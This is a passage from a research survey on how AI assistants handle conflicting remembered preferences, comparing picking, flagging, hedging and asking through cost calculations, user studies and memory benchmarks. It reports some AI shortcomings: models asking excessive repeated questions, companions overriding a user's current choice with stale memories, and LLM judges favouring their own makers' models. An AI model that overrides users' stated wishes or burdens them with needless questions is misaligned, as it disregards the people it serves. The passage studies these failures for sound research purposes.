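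With these numbers and no option to hedge, asking is better than flagging once *L* exceeds about 16. If the restaurant doesn't allow cancellations, *q* is zero, and flagging only lets the user discover a mistake she can't undo. The choice is then between picking and asking, and asking is better once *L* exceeds 7.5, so the stakes needed to justify a question are less than half as high when the action is irreversible.

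The comparison assumes that the user answers correctly, follows the right branch of a conditional answer, and loses nothing by correcting an error she catches. If a correction adds a loss of 3, the expected loss from flagging at *L* = 10 rises from 1.0 to 1.36, and hedging becomes the response with the lowest expected loss. If she answers wrongly 2% of the time, the expected loss from asking at *L* = 100 rises from 1.5 to 3.5.

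An overconfident assistant will ask too rarely. Michael and colleagues found an average gap of 0.09 between models' confidence and their accuracy. With a gap that size, an assistant might put *p* at 0.88 when the true figure is 0.79. For a booking with *L* = 20, it would calculate an expected loss of 1.16 from flagging, and would flag. The true expected loss is 1.88, so it should have asked.

The two mistakes are also seldom equally harmful. A vegetarian at a steakhouse may find nothing to eat, whereas a meat eater at a vegetarian restaurant only goes without meat. Suppose the first mistake has a harm of 10 and the second a harm of 2, and the assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that the user is vegetarian. The expected harm is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the vegetarian restaurant and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for the steakhouse, so the assistant should book the vegetarian restaurant, even though the user probably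 eats meat.

A question can also be worth asking when the answer will be used repeatedly. One restaurant suggestion at *L* = 0.5 doesn't justify asking, but twenty such suggestions have a total expected loss of 2, compared with 1.5 for asking once. This holds only if the memory system stores her answer and she wouldn't have corrected the mistake along the way.

### What an answer is worth

In decision theory, the *value of information* is the expected improvement from learning something before acting. In the simple case above, a correct answer is worth (1 − *p*)*L* compared with picking, because it removes that much expected loss. The value is zero if no answer would change what the assistant does, as when the only free table is at a restaurant that suits both diets.

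An assistant that asks whatever would most reduce its uncertainty can ask the wrong question. For example, asking what the steak dinner in September was about might explain a lot about the past without settling where to eat on Friday.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a method called REVOIR that has a language model estimate the value of a question before asking it:

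1. The model lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts possible questions, simulates how a user with each intention would answer, and estimates how good its best action would be after each answer.
3. It estimates how good its best action would be now. If the user can respond to that action, it includes the benefit of a correction.
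4. It asks only if asking comes out ahead after it subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering.

One test used 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked the user questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many.

In one version of this test, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR, here running on the small Llama 3.1 8B, then asked fewer questions, and its combined total of questions and corrections fell, while every other method's total rose. Weighing asking against acting also favours acting first when errors are likely to be caught.

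Giving a model more time to reason didn't have this effect. When GPT-5.4-mini decided whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think it used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

The other test, ADAPT, involves cooking tasks in a simulated household, where the user has unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama 3.1 70B and given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

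The examples account for much of that lead. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of preferences, roughly the same as the assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. Most of that assistant's questions therefore seem to have added little.

Neither test included memories that contradict each other. A developer could apply the method to such memories by treating "she is vegetarian" and "she eats meat" as the possible intentions, but the weights would come from a language model's judgement and could be overconfident. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose answer is useful only after a second question.

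### Too many guesses or too many questions

A simpler approach is to put a rule about asking in the model's instructions. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested several such rules on ambiguous factual questions, database queries and chart requests. For example, "senior" in a request about senior employees could mean age, rank or length of service.

Each simulated user had a short list of preferences that settled what the request meant. The user corrected the model if its answer violated a preference, and revealed a preference if the model asked about it. The user answered any other question by telling the model to use its best judgement. Dutta and colleagues counted three kinds of fault: wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. They called a conversation clean if it had none.

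The table shows GPT-5.4's results on factual questions. The first three columns of numbers are averages per conversation, and irrelevant questions count for less early on, when the model still has little information.

| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
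| Detailed advice on when to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Without instructions, GPT-5.4 mostly guessed. Telling it to ask prevented about two thirds of the wrong assumptions but lengthened conversations from 1.9 turns to 4.2. The model sometimes kept asking about finer details after a user had narrowed down a point. It also asked users to confirm things it had already inferred correctly. An assistant with a memory could likewise ask "You live in Los Angeles now, right?" before every local search.

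Dutta and colleagues wrote the detailed advice by having an AI coding tool find recurring mistakes in 600 conversations and turn them into instructions. The advice raised the share of conversations without faults by about eight percentage points on factual questions, nine on database queries and twelve on charts. The 600 conversations came from the same three sets of requests, so the advice may help less elsewhere. Even with the advice, more than half of the conversations in each set had at least one fault.

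A clean conversation isn't always the right goal, because the measure gives a repeated question the same weight as a wrong assumption. Compared with the detailed advice, the instruction to ask avoided 0.4 wrong assumptions per conversation but added about 2.5 repeated or irrelevant questions. With a penalty of 1.5 for each of those questions, the instruction to ask is better only if the penalty for a wrong assumption is more than about 9. The true threshold is higher, because this calculation leaves out the useful questions, which also take time.

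How often an assistant should ask also depends on the task. For charts, telling the model to ask produced more clean conversations than giving it no instruction (29.6% against 19.9%). The table of data limits what a chart request can mean, so the model asked few pointless questions. A conflict between two notes about diet is similar, since a single question can settle it.

The test provides little evidence about hedging. If a model gave several interpretations with an answer to each, Dutta and colleagues treated these as separate assumptions, so a conditional answer got no credit for covering the alternatives.

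### Noticing that a preference is out of date

An assistant can't decide whether to ask the user a question unless it notices that it may need to. This is harder when it already has a stored preference, because nothing seems to be missing. *AskStream* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in a test of models that watch a video as it plays and decide each second whether to wait, ask or answer. The test has 438 videos and 1,401 questions, in eight kinds of task.

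In one task, the model has a record of the user's past preferences and a request that depends on her current ones. It has to recognise that the record is out of date, ask what she prefers now, and use her reply in its answer. In a related task, the preference is missing.

The score gives equal weight to asking the right question at the right time and then answering correctly. Both parts give more credit to a model that acts promptly, so a score of 80 doesn't mean the model solved 80% of the cases. In the version below, the model chose its questions and answers from lists.

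| Model | Outdated preference | Missing preference | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.4 | 64.0 | 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.7 | 0 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.6 | 18.6 | 20.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 26.2 | 28.7 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.3 | 6.3 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0 | 4.6 | 17.6 |

Gemini did far better than the rest on both preference tasks, so current models can do this, but most don't do it reliably. Seven other models, built for live video, scored zero on both. When the models had to write their own questions and answers, Gemini's overall score fell to 29.2.

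Timing was a large part of the difficulty. Across the eight tasks, the general-purpose models most often went wrong by asking too early. In a task with blurred video, telling Gemini when to ask raised its score from 37.2 to 58.3. Timing is easier with a conflict about preferences, because the model can recognise the conflict as soon as the request arrives, without waiting for something to happen in a video.

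Every case in AskStream calls for a question. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise an outdated preference, but not that it doesn't ask when the stored preference is still current. A model could do well on the preference tasks by asking about every stored preference, which would make the memory useless.

### When the user hasn't decided

All these methods assume the user has an answer. But a user who sometimes eats meat may not have decided what she wants on Friday. In that case, asking takes up her time without giving the assistant anything reliable to act on.

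*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often form preferences during a conversation, with the assistant's help. In the study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, they could state a preference, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation.

Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study was small, and any written preference counted, so these figures may include answers written just to move on. The study still shows that a plain question can fail even when the user wants to help.

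Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers who couldn't state some preferences until the assistant had shown them an example or explained the feature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it had the full preferences from the start. When it had to talk with these shoppers instead, the two together chose the right product only 27.6% of the time after five turns. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions, many of which a user like this couldn't answer. The size of the drop depends on how the researchers designed the shoppers, but the result shows how badly an assistant can do if it relies on questions alone.

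For the restaurant booking, the assistant could show the user two menus and let her choose. She may find it easier to react to a menu than to say whether Friday's dinner should be vegetarian.

Some preferences never settle. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ideas without testing them, separates two reasons why an assistant may be unable to predict a user's choice. The assistant may have too little data about the user, in which case a question can help. Or the user's preference may really vary, in which case more questions will keep producing different answers. For the second case, the paper suggests that the assistant rotate among acceptable options, choose the one that is easiest to undo, or ask only when the consequences are substantial.

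To tell the two cases apart, the assistant needs a record of the user's earlier answers. If she has said "vegetarian" on some Fridays and "anything" on others, the memory system could store "Usually vegetarian, but decides each time."

### Asking budgets and reversible trials

An and colleagues also suggest letting users set an asking budget, postpone questions, or mark situations in which the assistant shouldn't interrupt. With a budget, the assistant also has to consider whether asking now could prevent it from asking a more useful question later.

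Suppose an assistant can ask only one more question before making two non-refundable bookings. It is 80% sure which restaurant suits the user, and a mistake would cost 10. It is 95% sure which airport she wants to fly from, and a mistake would cost 100. The expected loss is 2 for the restaurant and 5 for the airport, so it should ask about the airport, even though it is more confident about that choice.

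Allowing more questions brings diminishing returns. When Wang and colleagues raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's limit from one question per request to 16, its score rose and then levelled off at about 52. They used the task with blurred video, so the numbers may not carry over to questions about preferences, where each question also tries the user's patience.

A reversible trial can make a question unnecessary. For example, the assistant can book a table that the user can cancel for free, tell her about the conflict, and leave her time to object. If this raises the chance that she catches a mistake from 60% to 95%, the expected loss from flagging at *L* = 100 falls from 8.2 to 1.2, which is less than the expected loss from asking.

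But a free cancellation helps only if the user reads the message before the deadline. If she ignores most notifications, *q* stays low, and the assistant should ask before booking. The trial is also weak evidence about her preferences, because she may keep the booking without having read the message.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has long included advice on asking. One guideline in an earlier version was "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Under that version, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask as appropriate.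 This resembles the cost comparison, because an assumption matters most where a mistake would do the most damage.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has a subsection titled "consider context carefully" on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

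In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises how a model should behave under the updated spec. It should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with the user if she might not endorse her request on reflection, and use what it knows about her without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of her request.

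An assistant following this advice would choose a restaurant that suits both notes about diet, and ask the user if there isn't one. The Spec also warns models not to treat a prediction about what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

Mowshowitz also reports advice that the model should work information about the user into its replies silently or naturally where possible. This suits a conflict the model can resolve, such as the move to Los Angeles. If the conflict is still open, replying this way would hide a guess from the user. The phrase "where possible" allows for an exception, but the model has to recognise when it needs one.

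Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which he describes as emphasising character and virtue.

Written guidance also describes only what the developer wants. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new rules for memory, quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A business that relies on ChatGPT to ask before acting on a doubtful memory would therefore need to test whether it does.

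## How do people react to questions, flags and hedges?

The earlier comparison treated the user's reactions as fixed, such as the time she spends on a question and her chance of catching a flagged error. But people may read an answer less carefully after helping to shape it, or lose patience with an assistant that keeps saying it isn't sure.

No published experiment appears to have compared how people react when an assistant with two contradictory memories picks one, flags the conflict, hedges or asks. The evidence is therefore indirect, drawn from experiments on clarifying questions and uncertain answers in other settings, and from interviews with people whose AI companions remember them.

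### People check less after answering questions

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with a chat assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or arranging a dinner for friends. Half of them got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, then got a recommendation based on their answers.

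Every participant made three decisions. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For the smart lock, one part combined the requirement that the lock be installed within a week with a choice between installing it oneself and having someone else do it. The assistant asked about two of the three parts. One of its three recommendations met all the requirements, and each of the other two broke exactly one. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that a participant could install herself, as she wished, but that took two weeks to arrive.

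Participants had instructions to compare each recommendation with the requirements, which stayed on screen. They could then accept the recommendation unchanged or mark the parts they wanted the assistant to change.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Feeling that it understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | about 0.4 standard deviations |
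| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | about 0.4 standard deviations |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | 0.54 standard deviations |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | 15 points |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 13 points |

By the usual conventions, the effect on reading time is medium and the effects on the three ratings are small. Zheng and colleagues report the effect size for reading time. The effect sizes for the ratings are rough calculations from the published means and standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ).

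As intended, participants who had answered the questions asked for fewer changes on grounds of taste (11% of recommendations, down from 19%), and most didn't find the questions a burden. But they also spent less time on the answer, even when it contained no error.

Questions raised acceptance of faulty recommendations about as much as acceptance of correct ones. Participants accepted correct recommendations 22 points more often than faulty ones without questions and 24 points more often with them, so the questions did not make them noticeably better or worse at telling good from bad. Whether higher acceptance helps depends on how often the assistant is right. Two thirds of the recommendations in this experiment were faulty, far more than a useful assistant would produce.

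### Why errors near a question survive

Most of the extra acceptance came from errors in the parts the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with an error there, compared with 43% when the error was in a part it hadn't asked about and 39% when it had asked nothing. When participants requested changes, they also named the error less often (23% of cases versus 37%).

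One explanation, from research on conversation, is that when one person asks a question, gets an answer and acts on it, both take this as a sign that they understand each other well enough to move on. A participant who said she would install the lock herself, and then read a recommendation for self-installation, may have felt that installation was settled. But understanding her preference did not mean the assistant had checked the delivery date.

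The other explanation is that the text suited the participant better. The paragraphs on the parts the assistant had asked about matched her choice, while the remaining paragraph followed a randomly chosen option. She may have looked harder at the paragraph that didn't seem written for her. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the questions always came with tailored text. Zheng and colleagues think both played a part. Familiarity with the topic may also have made reading faster, though it doesn't easily explain why participants accepted more errors.

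The same thing could happen with a question about a memory conflict. Suppose the assistant asks, "Should Friday's restaurant be vegetarian?", the user says yes, and the assistant proposes a vegetarian place that puts cashews in nearly everything. A user with a nut allergy may be less likely to notice the problem now that food seems settled. The assistant should check its answer most carefully on the topic it has just asked about. Zheng and colleagues recommend such extra checks and warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people even less careful.

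A better confirmation would tell her what her answer did and didn't settle, for example: "It's vegetarian, as you asked. I haven't been able to confirm that they can leave out nuts." The downsides of asking should also include the errors she would have caught if the assistant hadn't asked. This effect is hard to estimate, because the experiment covered preferences rather than remembered facts, and nobody had to live with the lock.

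### A flag has to name the problem

At the end of the experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained the planted errors and asked participants whether they had noticed each one. The answers show that a vague suspicion helps little.

| What the participant reported | Accepted the faulty paragraph |
|---|---|
| Noticed the specific error | 24% |
| Suspected a problem but couldn't identify it | 90% |
| Noticed nothing | 92% |

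People may misremember what they noticed, especially once they've been told the answer. Still, the pattern suggests that a flag, like a hedge, should name the contradiction. "I may have outdated information about you" would only make the user suspect that something is wrong. Even a specific flag won't get every error corrected, since participants kept about a quarter of the errors they said they had noticed.

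Users also need a way to check a flag's claim. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 real exchanges with chat assistants to see what users did after reading an answer. About 32% of the answers that contained something to check referred to research, reports, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. A flag that begins "my notes say" has the same weakness if the user can't open the note. A link to the conversation about the steak dinner would let the user see at once that she had ordered it for her flatmate.

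When users replied to an answer that contained something to check, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Uncertain language was weakly associated with asking for support rather than disputing the answer. The data come from ordinary conversations, so they can't show that the wording caused the reaction. A model labelled the replies using only what users typed, so someone who looked up the answer without saying so would count as having accepted it.

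Flagging a contradiction also relies on users finding it worthwhile to correct the assistant. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional-support companion with a memory for 14 days. One participant said it treated an event from three days earlier as current even after a correction. Another had mentioned some occasional activities during setup, and the companion treated them as regular habits. Six participants said the companion took their feedback into account, but nine described corrections that didn't last or said they had eventually stopped correcting it.

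The sample was small and young, and the companion was a research prototype. But the problem would affect any assistant that relies on flags. If the user corrects the note about her diet and sees the same flag a week later, she has less reason to answer it. Each lost correction makes her less likely to catch a flagged error, so a developer who measured how often users catch errors in the first week would overestimate how often they do so later.

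### What an uncertain tone does

The best-known experiment on hedging dates from 2023, when chat-based search was new. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional assistant, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge.

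| What participants saw | Agreed with the assistant | Answered correctly | Wish to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Half beginning "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Half beginning "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No assistant | – | 74.2% | – |

The first-person hedge lowered agreement, raised accuracy and made people less keen to use the assistant. The impersonal hedge also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but those changes could be due to chance.

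Hedges placed at random made people more accurate. Participants in the first-person group did about equally well on answers with a hedge (75.7%) and without one (73.6%), which suggests that the hedges made them warier of the assistant in general. That wariness helped because the assistant was wrong half the time, and people who never saw the assistant did just as well. With an assistant that is usually right, the same wariness could make people reject good answers.

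Later work gives less reason to expect a general benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions. One group saw the model's answers with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another with a score for each step of the argument, and a third with uncertainty shown by shading on individual words. A fourth group saw only the answers.

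None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. Shading the words raised agreement with the assistant from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step made people less likely to follow the links (32% of answers, down from 56%) or search the web (25%, down from 34%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the scores to judge the answer instead of looking elsewhere. That would be risky because the scores came from the model itself, and models are often overconfident.

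A hedge can greatly help people catch an AI's mistakes if it appears when the AI is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people judge recorded moves from a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI partner places the one it thinks she means. She can't see its choice. When participants read only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from the right ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and added a hedge to wrong moves, they accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

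The researchers could put those hedges in the right places because they knew which moves were wrong. In another version, the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors. Participants deferred to these hedges but didn't make better decisions. An assistant with poorly calibrated confidence could therefore do harm by hedging, because it would cast doubt on good answers and leave bad ones looking safe.

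The precise descriptions helped too, and an assistant can give those without knowing whether it is right. If it had to choose between two conflicting notes when booking a restaurant, it can say "I've booked the vegetarian place on Mill Street" rather than "I've booked your table for Friday", which hides that choice. The precise version takes hardly longer to read, and the user can see immediately if it is wrong.

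### What people want from a companion's memory

Interviews can show what bothers people about a memory, but not how common each complaint is. *Before Bringing It Up* reports interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, conducted in two rounds. Six interviews were exploratory, and the other eight focused on times when a companion had remembered something, forgotten it, or raised it unprompted.

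Several people objected to memories that were accurate but no longer fitted the situation. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. Another asked for an iced drink and was reminded not to have anything cold. This user said of the companion, "He does not respect my current choice." As in the steakhouse request, a stored preference overruled something the user had just typed. A third had deliberately opened a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of it.

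But users didn't want the companion to forget. One complained about having to supply the same instructions and materials again. Others felt closer to a companion that remembered, as long as it didn't draw attention to its memory. One praised the question "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" because it returned to a shared activity without announcing that the companion had a memory. But when users wanted to revisit the past, they valued specific details from it.

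These accounts support applying a resolved memory without comment, as with the move to Los Angeles. They don't show whether people would welcome a flag about a real contradiction. Many of the examples came from role-play and companionship, where a mechanical remark spoils the mood more than it would during a restaurant booking.

Only one of the eight people asked for the companion to confirm memories before using them. Three others talked about inspecting, correcting or deleting what it had stored. Nobody argued against confirmation, but the group was small and most of them hadn't considered the question, so this is weak evidence of how often users would accept it.

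### The Reconsider procedure

The researchers turned the interviews into a set of instructions for a model, which they call Reconsider. Before it replies, the model runs five checks on each memory:

1. **Validity.** Whose information is it, how old is it, and does it still hold?
2. **Permission.** Has the user closed the topic, or told the assistant to ask before using it?
3. **Added value.** Would the reply be worse without it?
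4. **Timing.** Is there a reason to use it now?
5. **Scope.** Does the memory support everything the reply would take from it?

A strong result on one check can't make up for failing another. After the checks, the model ignores the memory, uses it without saying so, mentions it, or asks the user first. For the iced drink, the first check should be enough, because the user's current choice replaces the older advice for that order. For the table on Friday, the scope check should stop the model from treating one steak dinner as a change of diet, but the model may still have to ask.

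The permission check complicates the advice to name the contradiction. Under Reconsider, a request for permission shouldn't reveal the memory it concerns, because the question could be an unwelcome reminder. This matters much more for a divorce than for a steak dinner. If an assistant booking a table has conflicting notes about whether the user is married, it can ask how many people are coming without mentioning her marriage.

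To test the procedure, the researchers wrote 80 short scenarios and had five models answer each one twice, once with Reconsider and once with brief general rules. Two other models, GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1, compared the 400 pairs of replies without being told which was which. GPT-6 Pro chose the Reconsider reply in 36.5% of pairs and the brief-rules reply in 21.3%, a lead of about 15 points. Fable 5.1 also chose the Reconsider reply more often, by about 23 points.

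No person compared the replies, so these scores don't show that users prefer Reconsider, and the researchers don't claim that they do. The judges gave the same verdict on only 220 of the 400 pairs, and when both chose a winner, they chose different ones about a third of the time. In a separate rating task, each judge was relatively generous to models from its own maker. The scenarios also came from the same interviews as the procedure, so they tested it on the problems it was written to solve.

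Part of Reconsider's lead may come from its general advice on conversation and style, which the brief rules lacked. The researchers tested two of the models again, comparing the full procedure with a version that left out the parts about memory. The full procedure led by only 5.6 points with one judge and 7.5 with the other, which the researchers consider too little evidence to credit the memory checks.

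An assistant that doesn't know what a user means can admit it and still save her from having to explain from scratch. In one case, a user who was worried about both a delayed project and a lease renewal wrote that "that thing" was keeping her awake. Under the brief rules, the model named both worries and asked which she meant. With Reconsider, it said it couldn't guess and asked her to identify the problem. Both judges preferred the first reply.

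### Preferences about being asked

People differ in how often they want an assistant to ask them questions, and one person's preference may vary by task and change over time. Someone might let the assistant send work emails on its own but want to approve every message to her family. If it then sends a work email too early, she may want to approve work emails too.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around users' preferences about how an assistant should behave, including when it should ask and when it should simply act. A language model plays the four users, who are characters from two American sitcoms under changed names, and reacts to the assistant over 99 sessions that cover four months. Each character has 14 preferences, about a third of which differ between work and personal life. Each character also goes through five events, such as an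 action that goes wrong, and each event changes one preference.

The benchmark tests whether an assistant can keep track of such preferences, but its characters are fictional, so it can't show how many real people have these preferences or how often they change. With no memory, four current models chose the right way to behave 49.6% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Mem0, MemOS and a plain search through old messages left the result at about 50%. A simpler memory, which keeps a running file of notes and shows the model all of it, raised the result to 59.2%.

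Retrieval explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues found that the three systems that search for relevant notes had given the models a usable preference in 7 of 334 cases, while the notes file had given them one in 60 of 111. In one case, all the systems had stored a user's objection to an unprompted reminder, but the search returned the reminder or other events, not the objection.

An assistant booking a table would have the same difficulty, because its search for notes about restaurants would miss "stop checking every little thing with me." Developers would do better to keep preferences about asking where the model always sees them.

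The notes file helped the models follow changes over time, but they often applied a preference from one part of life to another. One character wanted to deal with personal matters one at a time, but wanted the assistant to organise several work topics together. Three of the four models handled his work topics one at a time too. Where a preference differed between work and personal life, the models got both right in only 14.4% of cases with the file, compared with 21.8% with no memory.

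A preference about questions is also a memory, so it can become outdated or apply only in some contexts. If a user told the assistant in March to stop asking about restaurants, and in September it booked one where she couldn't eat, she may no longer want it to follow the March instruction. An assistant may also know the right preference and still not follow it. When Li and colleagues told the models how a character wanted them to gather information, the models still tended to ask too little and fill the gaps with assumptions.

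Users could avoid some of these questions by setting rules in advance for what an assistant remembers. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 cases from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the cases into 15 categories and built a tool that lets users choose which categories to keep out of memory and make exceptions. The 15 people who tried the tool found it easier to use and trust than deleting memories afterwards, and valued making the effort once, at the start.

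That small study looked at what an assistant stores, not when it asks questions, but a user could set similar rules for questions, such as "always check before you spend money" or "don't ask about food unless you can't cancel." Under the second rule, the assistant could book a cancellable table and tell the user about the two notes, but it would have to ask her before paying for a set menu.

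## How is this behaviour tested, and how do current assistants do?

The main benchmarks for handling contradictory memories differ on what counts as a good reply. Suppose Bonita tells her assistant that she wants Japanese minimalist interiors for her apartment renovation, then later says she no longer wants that style and prefers a maximalist vintage one. When she asks for a design brief, the assistant could write it for the vintage style or ask her which style to use.

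The vintage brief would score well on *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Some of the benchmark's 500 questions are about facts that have changed, and the correct answer is the newest value. An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's replies, marks each reply correct or incorrect. Its instructions, reprinted in *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026), accept a reply that also mentions the old value, as long as it gives the updated answer. An assistant therefore gets the same mark whether it just picks the newest value or also flags the conflict.

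BEAM, the benchmark in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025), treats disagreement differently. Its contradiction questions test whether a model notices that two distant statements are inconsistent and asks the user which one is right. *SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses Bonita's case as an example of a contradiction and also calls for the assistant to ask. The table applies two of these rules to three possible replies.

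| Reply to Bonita | LongMemEval's rule for updates | SubtleMemory's rule for contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| "Here's a brief for a maximalist vintage apartment." | Right | Wrong |
| "Here's a vintage brief. You wanted minimalist before, so tell me if I should switch back." | Right | Wrong |
| "You've mentioned both minimalist and vintage. Which should I use?" | Probably wrong | Right |

LongMemEval's rule suits Bonita's case better because the words "no longer" and "now" resolve the conflict, and asking her would only make her repeat herself. But a rule that always rewards the newest value would also favour the steak dinner over the vegetarian note.

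TANGLE, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, includes only conflicts that can't be resolved, so no case has a single right answer. Judges grade how well each reply handles the conflict. MemConflict, STALE and the test of selective question answering all assume one right answer, though the last also lets a system abstain.

A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a system would do well on another. Mem0's score of 93.4 on LongMemEval shows that it can often supply the right fact, but it doesn't show what an assistant would do when the newest note doesn't resolve the contradiction.

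### Scores near zero on BEAM

BEAM contains 100 synthetic conversations, from about 100,000 to 10 million tokens long. Each has 20 questions, two of them about contradictions. Human reviewers checked the questions and broke each ideal answer into separate points. A judge gives a reply 0, 0.5 or 1 for each point, and the reply's score is the average.

The table shows how four models scored when they received as much of the conversation as they could take.

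| Model | Contradictions, 100K tokens | Contradictions, 1M tokens | Finding facts, 100K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.425 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.510 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.273 |

Tavakoli and colleagues also tried a memory system of their own and a plain search through past messages. Neither helped much, and no combination of model, method and conversation length scored above 0.053 on contradictions.

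Scores were just as low for the shortest conversations, so length wasn't the main problem. The models could also find facts. They may have found only one of the two statements and answered from it, or seen both and chosen one without comment, but the scores can't show which.

These results are weak evidence about current assistants. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and some were small, cheap models even then.

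### Better scores on SubtleMemory

SubtleMemory uses newer models. Its 1,522 test questions concern ten simulated users, each with a history of about 236 conversations and 212,000 tokens. The relevant facts come up during ordinary tasks. For example, a user who wants to stop buying clutter mentions that the things she keeps have simple lines and light wood.

The questions fall into three groups. In 377, the memories contradict each other, and the assistant is right only if it acknowledges the conflict or asks about it. In another 784, two similar memories apply at different times or in different situations, and the request makes clear which one to use. In the remaining 361, the memories are compatible. GPT-5.4 wrote all the replies in the table.

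| Memory system | Contradictory | Request decides | Compatible | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 50.4% | 84.2% | 59.6% | 70.0% |
| Mem0 | 46.2% | 83.5% | 61.2% | 69.0% |
| EverMemOS | 37.1% | 84.6% | 64.8% | 68.1% |
| MemOS | 23.9% | 74.0% | 54.0% | 56.8% |
| MemoBase | 16.7% | 38.9% | 33.5% | 32.1% |
| MIRIX | 14.6% | 60.5% | 49.6% | 46.5% |
| None; the right conversations supplied | 68.7% | 94.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% |

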